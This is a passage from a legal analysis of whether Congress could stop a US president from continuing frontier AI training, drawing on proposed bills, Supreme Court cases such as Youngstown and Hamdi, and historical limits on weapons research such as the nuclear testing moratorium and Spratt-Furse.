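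Government projects are almost certainly outside the bill. It covers an entity that offers a model to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it exempts models intended only for non-commercial use. It would not cover a Defense Department model for the department's own staff, so the armed forces would have little need for a waiver, and the draft has none. The Secretary must also update the definition of a covered entity every year, which would give the executive branch some control over the bill's scope.

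The bill gives the executive branch a power and does not prohibit it from doing anything. A president who wanted training to continue in any of the three cases would have no reason to object to it, unless his own Secretary read the Act too broadly and used it to halt a company's training run. The bill could even make it harder for a president to stop training. In 1952, the justices treated the procedures Congress had provided for strikes as a reason Truman could not invent another, and a company could make the same argument against a shutdown order that went beyond the Act.

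Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he has since won the chairmanship of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame duck session between the election and the new Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

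### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and it would pause other advanced development. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

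For a private company, this is a full prohibition that takes effect without an official's order. A president who told a company to train during the pause would be in tier three. A president would have some influence over how long the pause lasted, because presidents nominate department heads and direct much of their work. One who disliked the pause could hurry to staff the department and press it for lenient rules.

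Case B depends on whether the bill's definitions of "person" and "entity" include the federal government. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, states that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but it mentions neither federal agencies nor a presidential waiver. If the bill's definitions don't address the government, the presumption from *Return Mail* would exclude the Defense Department from "person", and opponents would have to argue that it is an "entity". That reading is possible, since the Bankruptcy Code includes government bodies in "entity" while mostly leaving them out of "person", but Congress had to write that into the Code's definitions.

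The penalties do not settle whether the statute would cover the government. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which makes no sense for a government department, but individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and officials are individuals. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 would also be a good model for defining who is covered, because it sets out both the coverage and the exception. It bans any "person" from making atomic weapons, and defines "person" to include every government agency except the one Congress put in charge of them. It also lets the president direct that agency to authorise the Defense Department to make weapons.

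The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and neither chamber has passed it. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

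### Permission from another statute

Even a clear ban does not put the president in tier three if a different statute allows what he did. The Supreme Court has sometimes been generous to presidents on this point, most notably in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iran had held American diplomats hostage since 1979. To free them, President Carter agreed in January 1981 to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that Iran owed more than $3 million, argued that he had no power to do this.

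Rehnquist's opinion for the Court treated the two parts of the deal differently. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) plainly allowed Carter to cancel the firm's court-ordered hold on Iranian assets, so that part was in tier one. Neither IEEPA nor any other statute allowed him to suspend the lawsuits. Rehnquist still upheld the suspension, because Congress had passed related laws giving presidents wide discretion in such crises and had long accepted that presidents settle claims against foreign governments. He reasoned that Congress cannot foresee every step a president may need to take, so its failure to authorise one does not necessarily imply disapproval.

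This goes well beyond reading a statute's words. But Rehnquist stressed that the ruling was narrow, and he relied on there being no sign that Congress objected. A stop statute would show that Congress did object. *Dames & Moore* therefore does little for a president whose project the statute names, though it helps if the project falls into a gap in the statute.

*Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) is more useful to the president because it involved a statutory prohibition. The Non-Detention Act of 1971 bars the government from detaining a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". American forces were holding Yaser Hamdi, a citizen who they said had fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan. The government cited the authorisation of military force that Congress passed a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The authorisation allowed the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force"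 against those responsible, but did not mention detention.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, held that this was enough. She reasoned that permission to use force includes capturing enemy fighters and holding them until the fighting ends, because doing so is such a basic part of war. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed, making five votes on that point. Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed. They thought that only a clear statement could satisfy the 1971 Act, because Congress had passed it with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans in mind. Hamdi still won the right to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. Because the majority found permission in a statute, it did not have to decide whether the president could have detained him without one.

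The Court has recently been much less willing to find large powers in general words. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports during such an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the statute lists many specific powers and that tariffs are not among them. When Congress gives presidents power over tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits. The same six justices described *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow".

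Only three of them, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government must show clear authorisation from Congress for a power of great economic and political importance. They wrote that emergency statutes are no exception and that the tariffs' effect on foreign affairs made no difference. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough and did not join that part. So no majority held that emergency statutes need especially clear wording.

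Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Samuel Alito. He regarded tariffs as a traditional way of regulating imports. He pointed out that two years before Congress enacted IEEPA, an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge under an earlier statute with the same words, which Congress then reused. He also rejected applying the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, where he thinks Congress usually intends to give the president discretion.

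A president defending a training run would find some support in that dissent, and also in the government's admission that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. Because of that admission, the majority had no competing constitutional power to consider. A president defending a training run would not make a similar admission about his power over the armed forces.

### The Defense Production Act and a vote for war

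In case A, the president's most promising statute is probably the Defense Production Act. It lets him require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other work. Congress grants most of the Act's powers for limited periods, so they would have to be in force at the time. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations.

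If the president placed a priority order for the finished model, the company could cite a section of the Act that protects anyone who complies with such an order from "damages or penalties", even if a court later finds the order invalid. This is a serious defence against a fine, but it would probably not prevent an injunction, which only requires the company to stop.

The harder question is whether the order makes the training lawful. A priority order decides which customer comes first, and nothing in that power suggests that a company may make what another statute has banned. A priority order for a chemical, for example, would not repeal a law against selling it. The stop statute would also be newer and far more specific, and courts generally prefer the more specific of two conflicting laws. After *Learning Resources*, it would be surprising if a majority found an exemption from a training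 ban in a general power over contracts. IEEPA looks even less useful, because it deals with property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

In case C, the president has a stronger argument. The example statute's prohibition lasts "until a later Act of Congress lifts it", and a vote authorising war is an Act of Congress. Citing *Hamdi*, he would argue that permission to use all necessary force includes the ordinary means of fighting, and that armies have always developed new weapons in wartime.

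If Congress authorised the war before passing the stop statute, it banned the training knowing about the war. If it authorised the war afterwards, the president can argue that the authorisation prevails as the newer law. But courts are reluctant to find that one statute has silently repealed another, and they usually require a conflict that cannot be reconciled. These two laws may be reconcilable, because the example statute leaves existing AI models in use and a country can fight a war with them. The comparison with *Hamdi* is also weak in one respect, because an army that captures enemies must either hold them or let them go, but it can fight without starting a particular training run. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court refused to read the same 2001 authorisation as enlarging the president's power to set up military commissions.

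A later appropriation could matter more than the vote for war. If Congress banned training in March and then appropriated funds in September for "training a frontier model at the Defense Department", the two laws would conflict. *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* suggests that a general research budget would not be enough to override the ban, but a line item naming the banned project might be.

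Congress can try to prevent such arguments by requiring any later law to lift the ban expressly. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 25 March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public. The moratorium would also continue until "such legislation expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

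That wording is useful but cannot guarantee the result, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The Supreme Court explained in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress may change an earlier law by implication, whatever the earlier law requires. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, applied this principle in 2000. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 bars inferring permission for hostilities from an appropriation unless the appropriation specifically grants it. The office nevertheless concluded that Congress had authorised the continued bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 by funding it. It treated the 1973 rule as guidance for interpreting later laws, and held that a later Congress could depart from that guidance without saying so.

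### Reading a ban narrowly

Under the doctrine of constitutional avoidance, judges who find two reasonable readings of a statute generally choose the one that raises no serious constitutional problem. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a statute imposing openness rules on committees that the president "utilized" for advice. Read literally, the statute covered the American Bar Association committee that gave the Justice Department its views on possible judges. A majority read "utilized" more narrowly, partly because regulating those consultations might have interfered with the president's power to nominate judges.

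In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board had no power to review the Navy's refusal of a security clearance to a man who had lost his job at a submarine base. The Court explained that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A judge who took that approach to a vaguely worded stop statute might well conclude that it did not cover the armed forces.

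Executive branch lawyers use avoidance more aggressively because they take a broader view of the president's powers and so see constitutional problems in more places. In January 2006 the Justice Department defended the National Security Agency's wiretapping without court orders by arguing that the 2001 authorisation of force, as the Court had read it in *Hamdi*, was a statute permitting the surveillance. It added that if there was any doubt, the surveillance statute had to be read to avoid a conflict with the president's powers as commander in chief. The argument's weakness is that Congress had already dealt with wartime wiretapping in the surveillance statute, which allowed it without court orders for only 15 days.

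The Court enforced a limit on avoidance in *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), a case on the detention of immigrants. Judges may choose between plausible readings of a statute, but they may not rewrite a clear text to avoid a difficult constitutional question. A vague ban, however, can help a president as much as a constitutional victory would. If his lawyers read it as excluding military projects, he can continue training and maintain that he is obeying the law, and a court that agrees will not have to rule on his war powers.

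### A weak draft and a strong draft

The effect of all this is easiest to see in two versions of the same law. Here is a weak one, also invented:

> The Secretary of Commerce may order any person to suspend a training run after finding that an AI model has shown a danger sign listed in this Act. No order shall apply to a training run that the President certifies as necessary for the national defence.

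It would be possible to vote for this draft believing that it stops dangerous training, and in a sense it might. But it would never stop training that the president wanted. The strong draft keeps the whole text of the example statute and adds four sentences:

> This prohibition applies in peace and in war. An order of the President is no defence to a violation. No other law, enacted before or after this Act, permits a prohibited training run unless it names this Act and expressly lifts the prohibition. This rule applies to declarations of war, authorisations of military force, appropriations and the Defense Production Act.

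The table shows which tier a court would probably place the president in under each text, assuming the Director has issued the certificate the example statute requires.

| | Weak draft | Example statute | Strong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: private company | Tier one, once the president certifies the run | Tier three | Tier three |
| Case B: government project in peacetime | Tier one or two | Tier three | Tier three |
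| Case C: government project in an authorised war | Tier one or two | Probably tier three, with a serious argument for tier one | Tier three, unless a later law lifts the ban |

The added sentences matter most in Case C. The president could no longer treat a general vote for war as the "later Act" that ends the ban. He would have to show that the new Congress meant to lift the ban without naming it, even though Congress could have lifted it expressly with one sentence in the war authorisation.

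The strong draft carries a risk, however. Under the example statute, a judge reluctant to order the Defense Department to stop a project in wartime could avoid doing so by reading the war authorisation broadly. The strong draft removes that option, so the judge would have to decide whether Congress can forbid the armed forces to build the model. If the judge decided that it cannot, the ban could fail for military projects in every later war. Drafters worried about this could add a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a statute if they strike down one part, so that private companies would still be bound even if the Defense Department were not.

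## Can Congress order a halt to military research, and has it done so?

In tier three the president keeps only the powers that Congress cannot regulate, so a court would have to ask which constitutional power allowed Congress to pass the example statute. Congress can make laws only under the powers the Constitution gives it, and a ban on a company's training run rests on a different power from a ban on the government's own.

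### The powers behind a halt

In case A, Congress would rely on its power over commerce. A frontier developer buys chips and sells access to its models across the country. The Supreme Court lets Congress ban such business, and even regulate local activity whose combined effect reaches a national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), six justices held that Congress could forbid a Californian to grow marijuana at home for her own medical use, although state law allowed it. Frontier training is a much easier case because it is part of an interstate business. The company might still argue that the ban violates its freedom of speech or that the government owes it compensation, but those rights belong to the company and would not add to the president's powers.

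The commerce power fits case B less well, because a Defense Department laboratory that trains a model for its own use isn't trading with anyone. Congress would do better to cite its power to raise and support armies and maintain a navy. Supporting an army includes deciding how to equip it, as Congress does every year when it chooses how many aircraft and missiles to buy. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a unanimous Court called this power "broad and sweeping" and held that Congress could use it to make universities admit military recruiters. The case is of limited help here, because Congress was backing the armed forces against reluctant law schools, and the Court did not have to choose between Congress and the president.

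Congress can tell officers what they may not do under its power to make rules for the armed forces, which Jackson thought might reach some command functions. That power applies less obviously to a contractor's civilian engineers. Article IV also lets Congress make rules for federal property. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), a case about wild burros, the Court said Congress's power over public land is "without limitations". The clause also covers other federal property, so it would apply to a government data centre and the model stored there, though probably not to computers the department rents from a cloud company.

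Finally, Congress may pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out its own powers and those of "any Department or Officer" of the government. Supporters of congressional power say this lets Congress regulate how the president uses his command. The president would answer that a law forbidding him to use a power does not help carry it out. Because of that dispute, the clause is better as support for the army power than as a substitute for it.

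Congress's power to raise and support armies is also its strongest power in case C. War does not suspend it, and the two-year limit on army appropriations means a president fighting a long war must keep returning to Congress for money. But the president may retain more power of his own in wartime, because Congress's power over military operations may have limits, and he will argue that the training run is part of the fighting.

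Congress can also refuse to fund military research. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not appropriated commit a crime under the Antideficiency Act, so a president defying a funding ban would need to find both the money and officials willing to commit a crime by spending it. But the Constitution limits funding bans too. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down a law cutting off the salaries of three officials whom a House committee considered subversive, because the law punished them without a trial.

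No court has decided whether these powers let Congress halt a military research project over the president's objection, so the best evidence is what Congress and presidents have done. In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, Barron and Lederman (2008) looked for every instance since 1789 in which a president had claimed a war power that Congress could not limit. They found that Congress had always regulated the conduct and organisation of the forces, and that presidents had generally accepted this until recently. They mostly studied the use of force, however, and limits on making and testing weapons are closer to a training halt.

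### Half-built frigates

One of the earliest limits is also among the closest to case B. In 1794 Congress authorised six frigates to protect merchant ships from Algiers and specified how many guns each would carry. The Act required work under it to stop if the United States made peace with Algiers. Peace came in 1796, before the ships were finished. President Washington told Congress that a sudden stop would be wasteful and asked it to decide what to do. Congress let him complete three.

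The government owned the ships, and the statute set a condition for halting work that the president had no power to waive. He thought an immediate halt was a mistake, but he did not argue that the commander in chief could finish the ships anyway. Congress compromised within weeks, so we don't know what he would have done if it had refused.

### The atomic bomb

Congress took control of the atomic bomb from the Army in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and barred other federal agencies from making atomic weapons on their own. The 1954 Act that replaced it kept this bar. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, objected to civilian custody of the weapons, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could make recommendations but had no final authority, according to the Nuclear Museum.

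President Truman had publicly supported an all-civilian commission before he signed the Act. On 31 December 1946 he transferred all atomic weapons, parts and plants to the commission. Truman (1946), in *Executive Order 9816*, cited both the Act and his position as commander in chief, so it is unclear from the order whether he thought he had a choice. But the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress in its first report that the order followed Congress's directions.

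The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is good evidence that Congress can decide who in the government may build a weapon, but weaker evidence that it can stop the building, because the president kept most of the control. The Atomic Energy Commission could make bombs only with his consent, which he had to renew every year. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that he also had considerable power over manufacturing policy. He could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, as Truman did in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he had it give the Air Force nine nuclear cores.

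### Anti-satellite missiles

In the 1980s the Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. Congress barred spending on tests against objects in space unless President Reagan certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union and that testing was necessary to avert clear and irrevocable harm to national security. Reagan certified this in August 1985. The next month the missile destroyed an ageing American research satellite.

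In December 1985 Congress replaced that condition with a much stricter one, barring the Air Force from spending money on another such test unless the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon of its own. Reagan opposed the restriction, but the Soviet Union did not test, and the missile never flew against a satellite again. In 1986 the Air Force twice aimed the missile at the infrared light of a star, which the restriction allowed. The Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988.

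Reagan did not want this limit but obeyed it for more than two years. His administration also did as much as the text allowed. A president facing a training ban would probably do the same, for example by having engineers improve an existing model in ways the statute does not count as a new training run.

### The halt to nuclear testing

The example statute most resembles the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment of 1992, which three senators attached to an appropriations bill for energy and water projects. The Senate approved it by 55 votes to 40, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. The amendment barred tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 over three and a quarter years, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. After 30 September 1996 the United States could conduct no underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts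 a nuclear test after this date", according to the U.S. Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

An earlier House proposal had a narrower exception. According to the League of Conservation Voters, it would have required the president to certify that a former Soviet republic had conducted a test. The exception in the final law required no certification and applied to a test by any foreign country.

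President George H. W. Bush disliked the amendment but signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. In his signing statement he called the testing provision highly objectionable and promised to seek new legislation. The following January, on his last full day in office, he reported to Congress that he could not design a responsible test programme within the amendment's limits and urged it to change the law. His administration conducted no tests in the meantime.

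President Clinton was more willing to halt testing. He extended the moratorium in July 1993 and never used the 15 permitted tests. His administration also treated the law as binding. In 1996 it opposed an amendment that would have loosened the coming ban. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record, the White House said that if tests became necessary, there would be time to obtain the money and "legislative relief" for them. The administration would not have needed that relief if it had thought the president could order tests on his own authority. The ban ended under its own terms when India tested in May 1998, but Clinton did not resume testing.

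The word "test" was also hard to apply. Hydronuclear experiments use so little nuclear material that they release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and officials disagreed about whether to allow them. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate debated a defence bill in 1995 that authorised a programme of these experiments, and Senator Jim Exon, one of the amendment's sponsors, moved to strike the programme from the bill. A training ban would raise similar disputes about small runs. The example statute avoids some of them by setting a size threshold, although a developer could still split one large run into several smaller ones.

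### The ban on small warheads

The Spratt-Furse provision of 1993 restricted weapons research, which the testing amendment had not done. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse added it to that year's defence authorisation act. It barred the Secretary of Energy from "research and development which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. It allowed research to keep existing weapons safe and reliable and to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. It had no presidential waiver. Clinton, who was already extending the halt to testing, signed the act.

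Spratt-Furse is the best precedent for a halt to research because it prohibited the work directly, rather than by cutting off funds, and before there was any weapon to test. It also lasted into the wars that Congress authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's administration became interested in smaller warheads, partly for destroying underground bunkers. It argued that the ban chilled research, since almost any work on warheads "could lead to" a small one, and asked Congress to repeal it.

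Barron and Lederman describe the same administration as boldly arguing that the commander in chief could disregard many laws restricting how he waged war. Yet it asked Congress to lift a research ban. Its lawyers may have seen weapons development as a matter for Congress. Or the administration may have expected to win the vote, since Republicans controlled both chambers, and seen no reason to start a constitutional dispute over early-stage research.

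Congress repealed the ban in November 2003 but required the Energy Department to get specific authorisation from Congress before beginning engineering work on a low-yield weapon. In 2018 the Trump administration requested that authorisation for a low-yield submarine missile warhead, and Congress granted it.

### The crime of developing a biological weapon

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 went further than the nuclear limits by making the work a crime. It applies to "whoever" knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. It does not cover work for protective or other peaceful purposes. President George H. W. Bush, whose administration supported the bill, signed it in May 1990. The Act put into domestic law a treaty that the United States had joined in 1975. President Nixon had already renounced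 biological weapons in 1969, so the Act did not take away anything the armed forces still wanted.

Government scientists later did work close to what the treaty and the statute prohibit. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent form of anthrax to check whether its vaccine still worked. Officials defended both projects under the exception for protective research and did not claim that the president could override the treaty or the statute.

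In a training ban, an exception for defensive work may matter more than a waiver. The Defense Department could describe almost any frontier model as defensive, because a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers can also find them in the department's own. The example statute has no such exception.

### AI in the annual defence acts

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and approves their programmes. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come in these acts. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

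Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary may grant waivers case by case for research or for national security work such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1509 limits funds for a military command network until the secretary gives Congress a plan for measuring its progress. These provisions show that Congress is willing to bar the armed forces from buying certain AI and to withhold funds for military software.

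The provisions on advanced AI are milder. Section 1535 orders the department to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how to adopt such systems and manage their risks. Section 1533 requires a standard assessment of the department's AI models. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that its definition of a major system excludes systems the department uses only for research and development, and those with fewer than 500 users a year. The project in case B would fall outside that definition during training.

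Congress has also asked for information about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Department policy requires senior officials to review most of these weapons, and section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives that policy. This arrangement leaves the department to set its own rules while Congress monitors it.

The act for fiscal year 2027 may be stricter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. That text would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, and it would bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House text calls for the department to update its own policy on autonomous weapons and includes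 a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The House passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with a Senate committee draft, and a month later *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to finish the bill. The main AI provisions in these acts and drafts govern how the armed forces buy, test and use AI, and none of them stops the department from training a model.

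### How far the comparison holds

The weapons limits support Congress in case B, but several worked through funding, a difference from the example statute that could matter. The anti-satellite limit was purely a condition on money, and the nuclear testing law combined a funding condition with a direct ban. A president could accept that Congress may refuse to fund a project but deny that it may forbid one it has already funded. Spratt-Furse and the 1946 Act are the best answers to that argument, because both contained direct prohibitions. Congress could also follow the 1992 model and add a funding ban to the example statute. The ban would need to cover future years as well, as it did when Congress barred the use of money from "any other Act for any fiscal year" to maintain the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2531*).

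Presidents also often partly agreed with the limits. Truman wanted civilian control, Clinton wanted a test ban, and nobody in the White House wanted germ weapons in 1990. Reagan and the elder Bush are better evidence because they objected and still complied. But Reagan had already had one successful test. Bush left office less than four months after the testing ban began, and the law allowed his successor to resume testing from July 1993. A president told to stop halfway through the most important military project of the decade would be under much more pressure to defy the law.

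The foreign triggers also made the bans easier to accept. The United States would not have had to refrain from nuclear testing while a rival tested, and seismometers can detect most underground explosions. The example statute stays in force even if China trains a more capable model, and seismometers cannot detect a training run. Congress could add a similar trigger, but someone would have to decide whether a foreign run had happened, probably using secret intelligence that the president controls.

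The precedents are relevant to AI even though nuclear warheads have almost no civilian use and AI models have a great many. That difference affects how much civilians would lose under a ban much more than it affects Congress's power to impose one. The president has less reason to call a model part of his command if it is a general tool that the Defense Department would also use for payroll and logistics. If he insists that it is a weapon, the limits on warheads and missiles become better precedents. His argument is strongest for a model between these two, such as one that would plan operations or break codes for commanders in the field.

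### What obedience proves

A president may obey a statute because he thinks he must, or because he agrees with it, lacks the money to do otherwise or does not want a fight with Congress. Only obedience from a sense of legal duty is good evidence of what the Constitution requires. Bush's plea to Congress in January 1993, the Clinton letter of 1996 and the request for repeal in 2003 are stronger evidence than silence, because each administration wanted more freedom, or expected to need it, and looked to Congress to grant it. But they are not admissions, because a president can ask Congress to change a law without conceding that it binds him.

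Courts can also strike down a practice that presidents have long accepted. From the 1930s, Congress put provisions in nearly 200 statutes that let it cancel executive decisions without passing a new law, and presidents signed those statutes. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held such provisions unconstitutional. A president defending a training run would cite *Chadha* to argue that his predecessors could not sign away the powers of the office. However, presidents had protested for decades that those provisions were unconstitutional, whereas Bush objected to the testing ban as bad policy.

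## Is there a war power that Congress cannot limit?

A president who defies the example statute without finding a gap in it has to argue that part of his command over the armed forces is preclusive, meaning that even a clear statute cannot limit it. A few presidential powers are certainly preclusive. Congress cannot cancel a pardon, and it cannot make someone else commander in chief, though Radical Republicans tried to in 1867. Vladeck (2024) points out in *The Broader Article II Implications of the Trump Immunity Ruling* that nobody seriously disputes examples this specific. The dispute is over whether the president also has a general preclusive power over how the country fights, which might extend to prisoners, surveillance or weapons.

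### The interrogation memo of 2002

The boldest official version of the override claim concerned torture. A 1994 statute makes it a crime to torture someone outside the United States while acting with official authority. In 2002, while the CIA was questioning captured members of al Qaeda, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales asked the Office of Legal Counsel what the statute allowed. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, drafted most of the reply, and Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed it on 1 August.

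Most of the memo was about the definition of torture, which Yoo and Bybee read very narrowly. They also argued that the president, as commander in chief, directs military campaigns, and that capturing and questioning the enemy is part of a campaign, especially when the enemy hides among civilians. In their view, Congress therefore could not regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters, just as it could not direct troop movements on a battlefield. They concluded that prosecutors should read the torture statute as not covering interrogations the president ordered in wartime, and that if a court rejected this reading, the statute was unconstitutional as applied to those interrogations.

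The first two steps are plausible, but the third does not follow from them. The president's power to do something does not show that Congress cannot regulate it, because the Constitution gives both branches powers over the armed forces. Under Jackson's test, Yoo and Bybee should next have asked which powers Congress had used. Article I lets Congress make rules about captures, make rules for the armed forces, and define and punish offences against the law of nations. Yoo and Bybee hardly considered these powers, and they did not cite *Youngstown*.

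Yoo later defended the omission in his book *War by Other Means* (2006). He wrote that the office had long thought Jackson's concurrence did not apply to the president's conduct of war, and that the steel case was about labour disputes, which belong to Congress. He has a point, since Jackson promised more latitude to a president who turns the armed forces against a foreign enemy. But Jackson also thought that Congress's rules might limit some command functions, and a lawyer advising on a criminal statute should at least have told his client so.

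The memo leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who by then ran the office, withdrew it that month. His successor, Daniel Levin, issued a replacement in December that did not discuss the president's powers. Levin considered that discussion unnecessary because President Bush had ordered officials not to torture anyone. The office did not reject the constitutional argument until January 2009, five days before Bush left office, when Steven Bradbury, then its head, did so and listed the Article I powers that his predecessors had neglected. Bradbury's rejection is not a court ruling, however, and a later head of the office could revive the argument.

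Supporters of a broad presidential power have better arguments than the memo's. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Commander in Chief Clause*, the clause forbids Congress to interfere with the president's authority over the armed forces. Delahunty and Yoo (2024) argue in *The Presidential Immunity Decision* that written law cannot foresee every emergency, so the framers wanted the office held by one person who could act quickly and sometimes in secret. They say Congress would destroy that advantage if it could bind the president by statute.

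This is a good argument for broad presidential power where Congress has not anticipated a problem. It is much weaker against a law like the example statute, where Congress foresaw that the armed forces would want to train a model and banned it anyway. Yoo has also long argued that Congress's proper check on a president at war is its control of money, which would still let it stop the projects in cases B and C.

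### What a commander in chief was in 1787

Before the Iraq war made the question urgent, almost all observers had concluded that Congress could not micromanage a war, according to Lederman's *Youngstown Category Three*. Lederman and David Barron looked for the historical basis of that view in two long articles published in 2008. The first covered the founding period and found surprisingly little evidence that the founders thought the conduct of campaigns was beyond Congress's control. Some of the evidence suggests that Congress could direct even troop movements.

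When the Continental Congress made George Washington commander in chief in 1775, his commission required him to follow whatever orders Congress sent. In *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause*, Prakash (2023) examines eighteenth-century uses of the title and finds that Britain and America had many commanders in chief, who answered to superiors. He concludes that the title did not carry exclusive authority over military operations. Prakash is a prominent defender of the president's control over the executive branch, so his conclusion is hard to attribute to a general dislike of presidential power.

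The Constitution changed Washington's position as commander. Congress could dismiss him or give him orders when he was a general, but not once he was president, because his command then came from the Constitution. This explains why Congress cannot appoint a rival commander. It does not show that the president may ignore a statute about what the forces may do, since the Constitution also gave Congress the power to make rules for them.

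The philosopher David Luban argued in *On the Commander in Chief Power* (2008) that the commander in chief clause was meant to keep the military under civilian control by putting an elected civilian in command. He argued that it was a mistake to read the clause as giving the president a general's claim to do whatever victory requires. If he is right, a statute passed by other elected civilians does not defeat the clause's purpose.

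### The small core

Barron and Lederman accept that the president has some power that Congress cannot limit, which they call superintendence. Congress cannot put a general in charge of a particular war and protect him from the president's orders or from dismissal. They think President Andrew Johnson was probably right to object when Congress effectively moved command of the army's work in the defeated South from him to General Ulysses Grant. Congress also could not write rules so detailed that the president had nothing left to command, though Barron and Lederman doubt any legislature would want to.

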